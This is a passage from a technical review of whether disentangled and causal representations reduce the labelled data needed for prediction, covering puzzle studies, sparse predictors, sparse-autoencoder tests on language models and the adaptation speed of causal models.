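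The researchers count anything up to 20,000 training steps as "few samples". Each step used 32 new labelled puzzles, so the first measurement came after 32,000 puzzles and the few-sample range extends to 640,000. Their result is evidence of faster learning on a hard task with plentiful labels, and implies little about what happens with 100 labels.

### What could reconcile the two

Part of the disagreement comes from the measures, since van Steenkiste and colleagues compared accuracies directly instead of taking a ratio. The tasks also differ, because predicting a factor requires reading one property of one picture, while solving a puzzle requires comparing pictures property by property. If each factor has its own coordinate, two pictures with the same background colour agree in that coordinate whatever else differs. In a mixed code, a change of shape can alter every coordinate and hide the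 match. This could explain why the FactorVAE score, which tests what stays constant when other factors change, predicted success better than most of the alternatives.

The choice of predictor is a less convincing explanation. Decision trees should benefit more from aligned coordinates than a neural network, whose first layer can undo a rotation, but it was the study using trees that found no reliable gain.

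The puzzle study is fairly strong evidence that disentangled codes did not just come from encoders that reconstructed the images better and so kept more information. Its FactorVAE scores had almost no rank correlation with reconstruction error (−0.02 on both data sets), and early in training they predicted accuracy much better than reconstruction error did. By 100,000 steps, reconstruction error was the better predictor, and lower error went with higher accuracy (rank correlations of 0.67 on dSprites and 0.52 on Shapes3D). With enough puzzles, a network can apparently cope with a mixed code, but it can't recover information that the encoder has discarded.

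### Image pairs as weak supervision

Most of the earlier codes were poorly disentangled, so in 2020 Locatello and colleagues trained 6,000 models on pairs of images that shared some factors and compared them with 9,000 models trained without pairs. On five data sets, the models that inferred which factors a pair shared had consistently higher disentanglement scores. The researchers could also choose good models without labels by picking those with the lowest reconstruction loss on the pairs.

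Models with a lower loss generally allowed more accurate factor prediction in tests with 10 to 10,000 labels. On the Shapes3D puzzles, a lower loss was associated with higher accuracy only early in training, which matches the 2019 pattern. This evidence is indirect because the loss measures how well a model rebuilds the images, so its correlation with accuracy can't separate the effect of disentanglement from that of better reconstruction.

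The same study included an early test of OOD generalisation. The labelled training set held one irrelevant factor constant (for example, every object was red), and the test set contained only other values of that factor. Boosted trees trained on 10,000 examples did better on the test set when the code had a higher disentanglement score. We would expect this because a coordinate that tracks only colour hardly varies among red objects, so splitting on it doesn't improve the tree's fit, and new colours then don't affect its predictions. If the code mixes colour with shape, new colours also shift the coordinates that the tree uses to predict shape.

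The test was easier than many real shifts for two reasons. The encoder's unlabelled pairs already included every colour, so the colours were new only to the predictor. Colour was also constant in the labelled data, so it wasn't correlated with the answer the way the lamp's brightness was correlated with the cube's material.

### Readable codes that are not disentangled

Nai, Wen and colleagues, in *Revisiting Disentanglement in Downstream Tasks* (2024), repeated the puzzle experiment with a wider range of encoders. Alongside 360 disentangled VAEs, they trained 360 encoders with BYOL. This method teaches a network to give similar codes to altered versions of the same image, but does nothing to separate factors. They tested the encoders with the original reasoning network and with a transformer. The table compares the best encoder of each type and gives its score on MED, a disentanglement measure,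 in brackets.

| Data set | Reasoning network | Best VAE: accuracy, % (MED) | Best BYOL: accuracy, % (MED) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | Original | 84.8 (0.60) | 87.1 (0.13) |
| Shapes3D | Transformer | 87.0 (0.68) | 88.0 (0.12) |
| dSprites | Original | 68.7 (0.29) | 72.2 (0.13) |
| dSprites | Transformer | 66.4 (0.29) | 78.1 (0.13) |

Only the gap in the last row is clearly larger than the variation between training runs. Still, the BYOL codes were much less disentangled than the VAE codes but did at least as well in every comparison. Their learning curves on Shapes3D were similar to those of the VAEs, so disentanglement was not needed for fast learning either.

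Nai and colleagues found that a linear model's accuracy in recovering the factors from the code predicted success better than disentanglement did. They argue that the 2019 puzzle study underestimated this accuracy and so overstated the importance of disentanglement. To separate the two, they compared each VAE's disentanglement with that of the five VAEs closest to it in linear-model accuracy. On Shapes3D, this adjustment lowered the rank correlation between FactorVAE score and the original reasoning network's accuracy from 0.56 to 0.26 after 1,000 steps, and from 0.62 to 0.10 after 5,000 steps.

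Matching codes in this way may remove some of disentanglement's real effect, because giving each factor its own coordinate is one way to make it easy to read. But a rotated code is just as readable to a linear model without doing this, and the BYOL results don't depend on the matching. Most plausibly, disentanglement gives a small head start on these puzzles, and linear readability accounts for most of what the earlier study attributed to disentanglement.

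### Label efficiency in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the few-to-many ratio. In *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching*, Chi, Liu and colleagues (2026) train an image generator that takes a separate code for each factor, then fit boosted trees to the codes. With 100 labels on Shapes3D, their method retains 89.0 per cent of the accuracy it reaches with 10,000, compared with 86.3 per cent for the best competitor. On MPI3D-toy, a set of images of a robot arm, the figures are nearly equal, at 75.9 and 75.7 per cent. They report only the ratios, not the underlying accuracies, so the ranking is hard to interpret.

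Their results allow a rough check on the role of disentanglement itself. Across their five methods, the rank correlation between DCI and the 100-label ratio is 0.9 on Shapes3D and 0.7 on MPI3D-toy. With only five methods, neither correlation is statistically significant, and the methods differ in many ways besides disentanglement.

Two scientific applications show larger reductions in the training data needed, though both use "disentangled" more loosely. *Causal Foundation Models* (2025) describes a model of starlight measurements that encodes the star's properties in one part of the code and the instrument's in another. A small network that predicted a stellar property from the star part did as well as or better than one using an ordinary shared code, with a tenth of the training data. This resembles a split between causes and confounders, and it can succeed without separate coordinates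 for the star's own properties.

*Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) uses "disentangled" to mean that a linear model can read the information out. It compares pretrained models of atomic structures by how much of the variation in geometric properties a linear readout explains. The readout from PaiNN explained 29.6 per cent with 50 labelled examples, while the readout from SchNet explained 26.2 per cent with 2,000. SchNet's readout had forty times as many labels, but the models also differ in architecture. The result is consistent with Nai and colleagues' finding that readability matters, but it does not show whether separate coordinates add anything.

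For most users in 2026, the practical alternative to a disentangled code is a large pretrained encoder. *Disentangled representations of microscopy images* (2025) directly compares the features of one such encoder, DINO, which is trained on images without labels, with a ten-coordinate disentangled code built on those features. On WHOI15, a data set whose images can contain several cells, classification was less accurate from the disentangled code than from the original features. The researchers suggest that these images may need more factors than the code could represent. Compressing the features into ten numbers can discard information that a task needs, and extra labels cannot recover it.

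Large encoders are only partly organised around the factors that people label. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) tested several, including DINOv3 and CLIP, which learned from images paired with text. On photographs of faces, the share of the codes' variation that lined up with the known attributes was 28 to 36 per cent of the attainable maximum, compared with 7 to 11 per cent for untrained networks. The variation that didn't line up may make learning from a few labels harder, or it may be why these encoders are useful for so many tasks. Neither study varied the number of labels, so we can't tell from them whether disentangling such an encoder's features would reduce the number needed.

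## Few-shot learning of new tasks with sparse predictors

The large studies of disentangled autoencoders disagreed about label efficiency, but theory clearly shows a benefit in one case. If a new task depends on only a few factors, and each factor has its own coordinate, a predictor that searches for a few useful coordinates can learn from very few labelled examples. The mathematics is sound, and two research groups have built training methods on it. Their results on natural images are harder to interpret because nobody knows the true factors in those images.

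### Three coordinates out of a hundred

Suppose an encoder gives every image 100 coordinates, and the label of a new task depends on three of them:

$$y = w \cdot z + \text{noise}, \qquad w \text{ has 3 non-zero entries out of } 100$$

Least squares estimates all 100 weights, so it needs about 100 examples even without noise. With fewer, many sets of weights fit the data equally well. A learner that assumes only three weights matter has 161,700 possible sets of three to choose from, but the number of examples it needs to find the right set grows only with the logarithm of that number. The usual estimate for s relevant coordinates out of d is $s \ln(d/s)$, which here gives 3 × ln(100/3), or about 10. Constants and noise raise the real number, but it stays well below 100.

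Checking every triple is slow, so people use the Lasso, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty $\lambda \sum_j |w_j|$. This penalty sets many weights to exactly zero. Ridge regression uses the penalty $\lambda \sum_j w_j^2$ instead, which shrinks the weights but rarely makes any of them zero.

Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, proved that the number of examples needed for logistic regression with an absolute-value (L1) penalty grows with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant coordinates. In simulations with 100 examples and a single relevant coordinate, the error was still very low with 1,000 coordinates in total. With the squared (L2) penalty, the error quickly approached 50 per cent, the same as guessing, as coordinates were added.

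### What a rotation does

Rotating the code z to $z' = Uz$ loses no information, and the weights $w' = Uw$ give exactly the same predictions, since $(Uw) \cdot (Uz) = w \cdot z$. But $w'$ generally has no zeros. If the three original weights were all 1 and the rotation spreads them evenly, each of the 100 new weights has size 0.17. Any three of the new coordinates account for only 3 per cent of the squared weight, so a predictor restricted to three coordinates is nearly useless.

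Ridge regression makes the same predictions from either code, because every set of weights has a rotated counterpart with the same predictions and the same sum of squares (here 3). But rotation raises the sum of absolute values from 3 to 17.3, so the Lasso penalises the correct weights heavily and loses its advantage.

Ng's lower bound extends this to any learner whose predictions stay the same when the training and test data are rotated together. Such learners include support vector machines with the usual kernels and ordinary neural networks initialised with normally distributed weights. For each of them, some task with only one relevant coordinate requires a number of examples at least proportional to the total number of coordinates. The reason, according to *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (2024), is that such a learner has to be equally efficient on every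 rotated version of a task, most of which aren't sparse.

Rotation-invariant learners remain at a disadvantage even when there are more examples than coordinates. Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hard labels sampled from sparse targets mislead rotation invariant algorithms*, studied logistic regression on normally distributed inputs with $d$ coordinates, of which $s$ are relevant. With $n$ examples, the error of a rotation-invariant learner exceeds the best possible by at least the order of $(d-1)/n$. A sparse learner can reduce this excess to the order of $s \log d / n$. For 3 relevant coordinates out of 100, these are $99/n$ and about $14/n$, ignoring constants. The sparse learner in their proof is ordinary gradient descent with each weight written as a product of two parameters, $w_i = u_i v_i$, which is enough to make the learner depend on the choice of coordinates.

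Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2022), in *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*, simulated 100 factors, with neighbouring factors correlated at 0.9, and gave Lasso and ridge either the true factors or a random rotation of them. When 5 factors determined the label, the Lasso on the true factors explained more than half of the variance in new data after 25 examples, while the other three combinations explained almost none. The Lasso reached its best performance with 50 examples on the true factors and 150 on the rotated ones. Ridge did equally well on both. When 80 factors determined the label, most of the benefit was gone. The few-shot advantage therefore requires a disentangled representation, a predictor that exploits it and a sparse task.

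There is also some evidence from real data. *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (2022) found that decision-tree methods beat neural networks on the original columns, but that randomly rotating the columns reversed the ranking. The trees had benefited from columns that are individually meaningful, such as age and weight. However, this evidence doesn't cover learned representations, because people chose the columns, while an image encoder has to find its own variables.

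### Learning the coordinates from many tasks

Ordinary training may partly recover the true factors. Reizinger, Bizeul and Juhos (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, proved that, under certain assumptions about how the data arise, standard classifiers recover these factors up to a linear map. The learned coordinates are still mixtures of the factors, so the Lasso loses its advantage unless something else identifies the right axes.

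Lachapelle and colleagues use sparse tasks for this. Each task t has its own small labelled data set $D_t$ and its own linear predictor, and all the tasks share one encoder $f_\theta$. Training has two levels. The inner level fits a sparse predictor for each task:

$$\hat W^{(t)} = \arg\min_{W} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{(x,y) \in D_t} -\log p(y; W f_\theta(x)) + \lambda \|W\|_{2,1}$$

The outer level adjusts the encoder so that these sparse predictors fit as well as possible:

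$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{Tn} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{(x,y) \in D_t} -\log p(y; \hat W^{(t)} f_\theta(x))$$

The penalty $\|W\|_{2,1}$ sums the lengths of the weight vectors attached to the coordinates. For a single output it is the Lasso penalty. If the encoder mixes lamp brightness with the cube's material, a task about material needs several coordinates and incurs a larger penalty, so training favours encoders that put the two in separate coordinates. The researchers also normalise the code, because otherwise training could lower the penalty just by making the code larger and the weights smaller.

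They proved that an idealised version of this procedure, with infinitely many tasks, recovers the true factors up to order and scale. The proof makes these assumptions:

- The distribution of labels determines the scores that produced it.
- No factor is an exact linear combination of the others.
- The tasks' weights vary in every direction, including among tasks that use the same factors.
- For each factor, the tasks that ignore it must between them use all the other factors.

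The third condition rules out a small set of fixed tasks. Suppose three tasks have weights (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) on three factors. Lachapelle and colleagues construct a mixed code in which the same tasks have weights (2, 0, 2), (4, 2, 0) and (0, 4, 4). Every task still uses two coordinates, so sparsity alone cannot distinguish this code from the true factors. The fourth condition would fail for the cube photographs if every task that involved the cube's position also involved the finger's.

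Unlike many such theorems, this one allows the factors to depend on each other, as causal variables usually do. Yao, Rancati and colleagues classify the approach as a form of causal representation learning. However, neither the theorem nor the few-shot argument uses the arrows between the factors, so a disentangled representation with no causal graph would bring the same benefit.

The approach also needs many earlier tasks. If each task uses each factor independently with probability $p$, Lachapelle and colleagues show that the fourth condition fails for $m$ factors and $T$ tasks with probability at most $m(m-1)(1-p(1-p))^T$. For 100 factors, each relevant to 3 per cent of tasks, this bound drops below 1 per cent only after about 470 tasks. These earlier tasks need labels too, so the approach may help with few-shot learning of a new task without reducing the total amount of labelled data.

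The method worked well on Shapes3D, where the factors are known. Each training task had 50 examples and used each of the six factors with probability one half. With independent factors, the learned code had an MCC of 0.99, compared with 0.63 without the penalty. With factors correlated at 0.9, it scored 0.96, compared with 0.79 for the version with a ridge penalty. MCC gives codes inflated scores when factors are correlated, but DCI showed the same trend. When every task used all six factors, the sparse method did worse than the ridge version, as the theory would suggest. These scores are for the best penalty strength, which would be hard to find without the true factors because accuracy on held-out data doesn't distinguish a disentangled code from a mixed one.

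Their test on photographs showed no gain in accuracy. It used *mini*ImageNet, a standard few-shot benchmark, with five labelled images from each of five classes and a code of 16,000 coordinates. The sparse predictors were about as accurate as dense ones at a sparsity of around 30 per cent, and less accurate when the penalty made them sparser. Lachapelle and colleagues did achieve their aim of showing that sparse predictors could match dense ones, but the simulation results had suggested that sparse predictors would be more accurate with few examples. One likely reason for the difference is that telling five kinds of object apart in photographs depends on many factors.

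### Making tasks share coordinates

Fumero, Wenzel and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging sparse and shared feature activations for disentangled representation learning*, start from a weakness of using sparsity alone. If the code has more coordinates than there are factors, the encoder can store the lamp's brightness twice and let different tasks use different copies. Each task is still sparse. They therefore add a second penalty. Let $\tilde\phi_m$ be coordinate m's share of the total absolute weight across a batch of tasks. The full penalty on the task predictors is

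$$\alpha \cdot (\text{average absolute weight}) \; - \; \beta \sum_m \tilde\phi_m \log \tilde\phi_m$$

The second term is an entropy, which is low when the tasks reuse the same coordinates. A proof for the ideal case holds even when the number of factors is unknown, but it assumes that the factors are independent, an assumption Lachapelle and colleagues did not need.

In a test with three true factors and six coordinates, DCI disentanglement was 0.28 with no penalty, 0.72 with a sparsity penalty alone and 0.99 with both sparsity and sharing penalties. When the sharing penalty was too strong, DCI fell to 0.31 because the tasks together used too few coordinates. In separate tests, the two penalties raised DCI from 0.17 to 0.70 on dSprites and from 0.44 to 0.88 on Shapes3D, while accuracy on familiar kinds of task hardly changed.

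The penalties made a larger difference on new kinds of task. The researchers trained on two-way tasks that depended on at most two factors, such as judging whether a big object is on the right, and tested on tasks that combined more. The penalties raised accuracy from 72.6 to 83.0 per cent on tasks with three factors, and from 59.9 to 76.8 per cent on tasks with five. The penalised model was also 4.5 points better on familiar tasks, so only part of the gap comes from the new combinations. Still, this is the most direct evidence in either paper that these codes help with new tasks, since the factors are known and the control differs only in the penalties.

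### Few-shot results on natural images

Fumero and colleagues then tested adaptation to new domains on four datasets. PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, VLCS combines four photograph collections, and OfficeHome has 65 kinds of object in four styles. In Waterbirds, land and water birds appear on artificial backgrounds that match the type of bird in about 95 per cent of the training images. The table compares their encoder with one trained by ERM when the new predictor is fitted to 1, 5 or 10 labelled images per class.

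| Data set | ERM: accuracy with 1 / 5 / 10 labels (%) | Fumero and colleagues: accuracy with 1 / 5 / 10 labels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | 80.5 / 87.1 / 87.9 | 81.5 / 88.3 / 90.4 |
| VLCS | 59.7 / 71.7 / 74.0 | 68.2 / 74.5 / 77.3 |
| OfficeHome | 56.4 / 75.7 / 81.0 | 58.4 / 77.0 / 82.0 |
| Waterbirds | 79.8 / 79.8 / 84.2 | 88.4 / 87.6 / 89.2 |

Their method wins every comparison, but often by only a point or two. If the gain came from needing fewer examples, it should shrink as the number of labels increases. It shrinks on three of the data sets, but on PACS it grows from 1.0 to 2.5 points.

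Fumero and colleagues also tested the encoders without any labels from the new domain. Average accuracy rose from 85.7 per cent with ERM to 87.5 with their method on PACS, from 67.5 to 70.9 on OfficeHome and from 77.4 to 78.4 on VLCS. Their method was the best on PACS and OfficeHome among the wider set of methods in their appendix. Three others did slightly better on VLCS, led by CORAL, which aligns the correlations between features across domains, at 78.8. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from different hospitals, accuracy on the test hospital rose from 70.3 to 74.1 per cent. Applying the sharing penalty at test time as well raised it to 85.5, but lowered accuracy on the validation hospital from 89.9 to 84.0.

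It is unclear how much of this is due to disentanglement. Fumero and colleagues say that they cannot measure disentanglement on real data, that their theorem's assumptions probably fail there, and that a single set of true factors may not exist. They fitted the same kind of sparse predictor on top of the ERM encoder, so the benefit must come from how they trained their own encoder. But that training differed from ERM in more than the penalties. It used a stream of small tasks, and they note that some of these would by chance lack the spurious correlation present in the full data set, which alone could make an encoder rely less on the background. Training on the same stream with both penalties switched off would show how much the penalties add. The synthetic experiments included this control, but the experiments on natural images compared the method with ERM and other complete methods.

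The Waterbirds results suggest that most of the gain requires only a causal/confounder split, with the bird in one part of the code and the background in the other, rather than one coordinate per factor. With one label per class, accuracy on land birds over water rose from 43.8 to 81.9 per cent, while accuracy on land birds over land fell slightly, so most of the gain comes from images with misleading backgrounds.

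Results on the standard few-shot benchmarks are mixed. On *mini*ImageNet with five labelled images per class, Fumero and colleagues list accuracies of 76.6 per cent for their method, 70.0 for Lachapelle and colleagues' method and 78.6 for MetaOptNet, which uses dense predictors. On CIFAR-FS, a similar benchmark with smaller images, Fumero and colleagues' method beats MetaOptNet by 86.9 to 84.2. All these methods used the same type of 12-layer network, but other training details may differ. Lachapelle and colleagues' method is essentially MetaOptNet with a sparsity penalty, and in their own tests a moderate penalty did not reduce accuracy, so the penalty may not explain the whole 8.6-point gap between the two methods on *mini*ImageNet.

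### Tests on language models in 2025

The largest recent test of sparse prediction with scarce labels is *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which classified text using sparse autoencoders. These re-express a language model's internal vector as a much longer one with few active entries. Each entry, or feature, ideally stands for one concept. On 113 classification tasks with between 2 and 1,024 training examples, the researchers fitted Lasso-style classifiers to the 16 or 128 features that differed most between the classes. They then tested whether adding these classifiers to a set of ordinary methods, and choosing among them all by validation score, improved test accuracy. On average it made no difference at any number of examples. On eight tasks with shifted test data, the sparse classifiers often did worse than plain logistic regression.

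This is evidence against the practical claim, at least for these autoencoders, but it doesn't contradict the theory, which assumes that each relevant factor has one coordinate. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption using generated sentences with four known properties: voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. Most features responded to only one property, so disentanglement scores were high. But each property was spread over many features, and a classifier generally needed about ten of them to reach its full accuracy.

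This splitting raises the number of examples needed. In a code with 16,000 features, a task that depends on three concepts needs on the order of 3 × ln(16,000/3), or 26 examples, if each concept has one feature. If each concept takes ten features, the estimate rises to 30 × ln(16,000/30), or 188. Fumero and colleagues' sharing penalty addresses the same problem. However, Mueller and colleagues did not measure accuracy with few labels, and they studied smaller language models, so feature splitting is only a possible explanation for Kantamneni and colleagues' result.

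## Speed of adaptation after one causal mechanism changes

Sparse predictors can exploit separate factors without knowing which causes which, but Bengio, Deleu and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms*, proposed a benefit that depends on causal direction. If an outside change affects only the cause, a model factorised in the causal direction should adapt to the new data faster than one factorised in reverse. They then used adaptation speed to infer which variable was the cause. Later work confirmed the prediction for changes in the cause but found that changes in the effect can favour the reverse model. Most of the experiments also give the model the variables instead of having it learn them, so they are weak evidence about representations learned from images.

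### Nine numbers or ninety-nine

Suppose the finger and the cube can each be in one of ten positions, and the finger pushes the cube. A model of the pair can use either factorisation:

$$P(F,C) = P(F)\,P(C|F) = P(C)\,P(F|C)$$

A distribution over ten positions has 9 free parameters, because the probabilities add up to 1. The table for P(C|F) holds one such distribution for each finger position, so it has 90. Each factorisation therefore has 99 free parameters, and both fit data from a single distribution equally well, so such data can't show which one is causal.

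Now someone reprograms the finger to spend more time on the left. P(F) changes but P(C|F) does not, so the causal model has 9 numbers to relearn. In the reverse model, both P(C) and P(F|C) change, as in the weather-station example, so all 99 numbers may need relearning. Bengio and colleagues argue that the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters to relearn. They also prove that if a mechanism has not changed, and its module already fits it and has the right causes as inputs, the module's expected gradient is zero, so training on the new data does not change the module on average.

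Bengio and colleagues tested this on simulated variables with ten values each. For each of 100 training distributions, they made 100 changes to the cause, giving 10,000 runs. The causal model adapted faster, with the largest gap in the first 10 to 20 examples, but the two models reached the same likelihood with more data. They expected the causal model's advantage to be smaller if P(C|F) had changed instead.

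### Adaptation speed as a training signal

To learn the direction, Bengio and colleagues store the belief that the finger moves the cube as a probability $\sigma(\gamma)$, where $\sigma$ maps any number γ to a value between 0 and 1. In each episode the cause gets a new distribution, and both models adapt to 20 examples from it. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the likelihood that a model assigns to the new examples over the course of adaptation. The gradient of the loss is

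$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{R}}{\partial \gamma} = \sigma(\gamma) - \sigma(\gamma + \Delta), \qquad \Delta = \log \mathcal{L}_{F \to C} - \log \mathcal{L}_{C \to F}$$

If the belief is 0.5 and the causal model is ahead by Δ = 1, the second term is 0.73, so gradient descent raises the belief. In the simulations, the belief approached 1 within 500 episodes, which used up to 10,000 examples from 500 different interventions. Finding the direction this way can therefore take far more data than any single adaptation saves.

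The same signal can train an encoder. In this experiment, the learner saw two numbers, X and Y, produced by rotating the true cause and effect by an unknown angle. The encoder, which Bengio and colleagues call the simplest possible, applied a second rotation and had to learn only its angle. If the encoder's output still mixes cause and effect equally, models of both causal directions adapt equally fast. Training the angle together with γ produced a value that undid the mixing. An image encoder has to learn millions of parameters, and the experiment provides no evidence that the signal is strong enough for that.

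### The distance to the new optimum

Bengio also co-wrote the main reply. Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models*, point out that the usual guarantees for stochastic gradient descent do not depend on the number of parameters to update. For the average of the parameters over T steps, with one new example per step, the bound on the remaining error is

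$$\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^* \,\|\, p_{\bar\theta})\right] \leq \frac{\|\theta^{(0)} - \theta^*\|^2/c + cB^2}{2\sqrt{T}}$$

Here $\theta^{(0)}$ is the starting point, $\theta^*$ is the nearest optimum for the new distribution $p^*$, c sets the step size and B is an upper limit on the size of the gradients. B is the same for both models, so the difference comes from the distance between $\theta^{(0)}$ and $\theta^*$. If each model uses its best step size, the number of examples that the bound requires is proportional to the square of this distance.

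For a change in the cause, the distances support the original prediction. The models store probabilities as scores, which are logarithms up to a constant. By Bayes' rule,

$$\log P(F|C) = \log P(F) + \log P(C|F) - \log P(C)$$

When only P(F) changes, the scores in every row of the P(F|C) table shift by the same amounts as the scores of P(F). The reverse model must make this change for each of the K cube positions, so its squared distance is at least K times that of the causal model. The 9 numbers that changed determine all 99 of its new numbers, but it adapts slowly because it learns each row separately.

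When the change is in the effect, either model can start closer to its optimum. Suppose someone lifts the cube and puts it down without regard to the finger. Le Priol and colleagues show that the causal model starts closer only if the new distribution of cube positions lies within a certain distance of a point near the average of the old rows of P(C|F). Otherwise, the reverse model starts closer. The table gives the number of parameters to relearn with ten positions, alongside Le Priol and colleagues' results. Those results come from simulations with 20 values, except for the one in the third row, which is theoretical.

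| What changes | Numbers to relearn (causal / reverse) | Which model has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Where the finger tends to be | 9 / 99 | Causal |
| Someone places the cube without regard to the finger | 90 / 99 | Reverse or neither, depending on the starting distribution |
| The same, but finger and cube were already independent | 90 / 9 | Reverse |
| How the cube responds to one finger position | 9 / 99 | No consistent advantage |

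The last row is the strongest evidence against the counting argument. A patch of oil near one finger position changes a single row of P(C|F), which is as sparse as the change in P(F), and the parameter counts are the same. Yet the two distances are on a similar scale, and the simulations showed no significant advantage for the causal model. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) still uses the original argument that only parts of a causal model need adapting, but that can be true even if the causal model adapts no faster.

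The results also depend on how researchers generate the starting distributions. Bengio and colleagues drew every row of the table uniformly from all possible distributions. Averaging over the rows makes the effect's distribution flatter than the cause's. When each variable has ten values, a rule that picks the flatter variable as the effect is wrong only about once in a thousand cases, so the causal direction could be inferred without any intervention. When Le Priol and colleagues removed this asymmetry, the causal model's advantage after a change in the cause became slight. The factor of K in squared distance still holds in that case, so the bound is evidently a rough guide to adaptation speed.

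A learner that doesn't know where the changes occur would see a mixture of changes to the cause and changes to the effect. When results were averaged over equal numbers of each, the causal model still adapted faster with the original distributions. With the symmetric distributions, the average gave no usable signal because it was dominated by the much larger errors after changes to the effect. For pairs of ten-dimensional normal variables, the causal model adapted slightly faster after changes to the cause, and the two models adapted equally fast after changes to the effect. *Adaptation Speed Analysis for Fairness-aware Causal Models* (2023) adds a third variable, a sensitive attribute, and finds that the two models adapt equally fast when only the distribution of that attribute changes.

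### Graphs with ten or twenty variables

*On the Generalization and Adaption Performance of Causal Models* (Scherrer, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) extended the comparison to simulated graphs of 10 or 20 variables. It tested six models, each with one small neural network per variable, on predicting each variable from the others after an intervention on one of them. Two models used all the other variables as inputs, and one of these was also trained specifically to adapt quickly. Three received part of the true graph. One of them received each variable's causes, one its effects, and one both without the directions of the links. The sixth model learned each variable's causes from data.

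With little training data, the models that were given the causes or learned them predicted better without any adaptation than the two that used all the variables, especially on large, sparse graphs. But with 20 variables, the model that used both causes and effects had the best average score. An effect often helps predict its cause, and it stays reliable unless the intervention targets that effect.

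When an intervention changes an effect, that effect becomes a misleading clue to its cause. Suppose a motor drives the finger and someone lifts the cube. A model that infers the finger's position from both the motor and the cube will be wrong, while a causal model uses only the motor. Scherrer and colleagues found that non-causal models could fail catastrophically at predicting the causes of the altered variable, even with 1,000 training samples and even though all the models had similar average scores. Knowing the causal directions therefore helped more in the worst cases than on average.

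In the few-shot tests, the four models with restricted inputs adapted considerably faster than the two that used every input, which tended to overfit when they had ten or fewer new examples. The causal models were only slightly faster than the other restricted models. Most of the few-shot gain probably came from giving each network fewer inputs, since even the model with reversed arrows showed much of that gain. The causal models did largely confine their updates to the affected network, as the theory of sparse change predicts. Weighting each network's update by how badly it fitted the new data further improved their adaptation when examples were scarce.

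Three of the models were also given the true graph. The model that learned its graph needed more training data to match their performance, which matters if the purpose of using causal structure is to reduce the data needed.

### Finding the direction without adapting

Li, Hestness and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Disentangle Causal Representations*, dropped the adaptation step. They train one network to predict B from A and another to predict A from B, then measure how much each network's loss rises on the changed distribution. If A is the cause and only P(A) has changed, P(B|A) still holds, so the first network should lose less. With G for the rise in loss, the score is

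$$S = G_{B \to A} - G_{A \to B}$$

and a positive value indicates that A causes B. On variables with ten values, this method found the right direction in all 100 runs after 3 iterations, compared with 33 for Bengio and colleagues' method. For the rotation encoder, it reached the right angle after about 220 iterations instead of 410. These two comparisons are the source of the claim that the method is "1.9–11.0×" more sample efficient.

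The learner needs fewer examples from the changed distribution to choose between two causal directions or find one angle. Li and colleagues did not train a predictor on the resulting representation for any further task, so their figures don't show whether such a task would need fewer labelled examples.

Li and colleagues also found a case in which the correct causal model adapts more slowly. They gave the cause, A, a complicated distribution with 200 hidden components, which made P(A) harder to relearn than everything in the reverse model. Their score avoids this problem because it ignores P(A), but it can fail in other ways. In one example, the probability that A takes its first value falls from 0.4 to 0.2 after the change. This makes A easier to predict, so the network that predicts A from B does better on the new data even though what it learned is out of date. The resulting score is −0.086,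 which indicates the wrong causal direction.

Their one test on real measurements used altitude and temperature, and they split the data so that the distribution of altitude differed between the two sets. The method chose the right causal direction in all 1,000 runs. When they added noise with a standard deviation five times that of the data, it was right 63.9 per cent of the time.

### Reusing learned modules

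*Adapting, Fast and Slow* (Jalaldoust and Bareinboim, 2025) measures prediction directly, for a learner with plenty of data from a source domain and only a few examples from a target domain. In one example, all variables are digits, and the label is $X_1 - X_2$ plus noise in the source but $X_3 - X_2$ plus noise in the target, both modulo 10. No set of inputs has the same relation to the label in both domains, but the learner can reuse the subtraction. It can build 98 candidate predictors that differ in their inputs and in whether they use the source data, then pick the one that performs best on held-out target examples. This takes far less target data than learning a separate prediction for each of the 1,000 input combinations.

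In simulations where the source contained every mechanism the target needed, a full search over such candidates needed about 5 target examples to match a learner that knew the true structure, or about 15 when the target data had no intermediate steps. When the target used a multiplication absent from the source, the search did no better than training on the target data alone. The method also learned to compute greatest common divisors from about 20 worked examples by combining maximum, minimum and remainder modules. Training on the target data alone was still measurably worse after 1,000 examples.

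This is good evidence for few-shot learning with causal modules, but the variables were discrete and given in advance. A full search also becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Jalaldoust and Bareinboim's neural version avoids the search but loses part of the benefit. On the divisor task, it was about as inaccurate as target-only training with the fewest examples.

A neural system may also misidentify which module has changed. *Compositional Shift Algebra* (2026) describes a simulated robot task in which a learned gate was meant to identify the changed modules and update only those. Its accuracy on the dynamics module was 0.71, which the researchers considered too low to present the gate as a working method.

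Few experiments on adaptation speed start from raw images or similar observations. *Variational Causal Dynamics* (2022) learns a representation from high-dimensional observations together with a causal model of how it changes over time, and reports that updating only the changed mechanisms makes adaptation much more data-efficient. In *SPARTAN*, Lei, Schölkopf and Posner (2024) assume that another model has divided the scene into objects, and train a network to learn which objects influence each other at each moment. To adapt to new dynamics, they keep the network's weights fixed and fit a single vector that describes the change. They report significantly better few-shot adaptation than earlier object-based models.

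In both systems, however, the arrows run from one moment to the next, so their direction follows from the order of events in time. The gains are evidence that sparse connections and local updates help, but it remains unclear whether the causal direction itself speeds up adaptation when the learner has to find the variables in images.

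## Transfer from a simulated to a real robot finger

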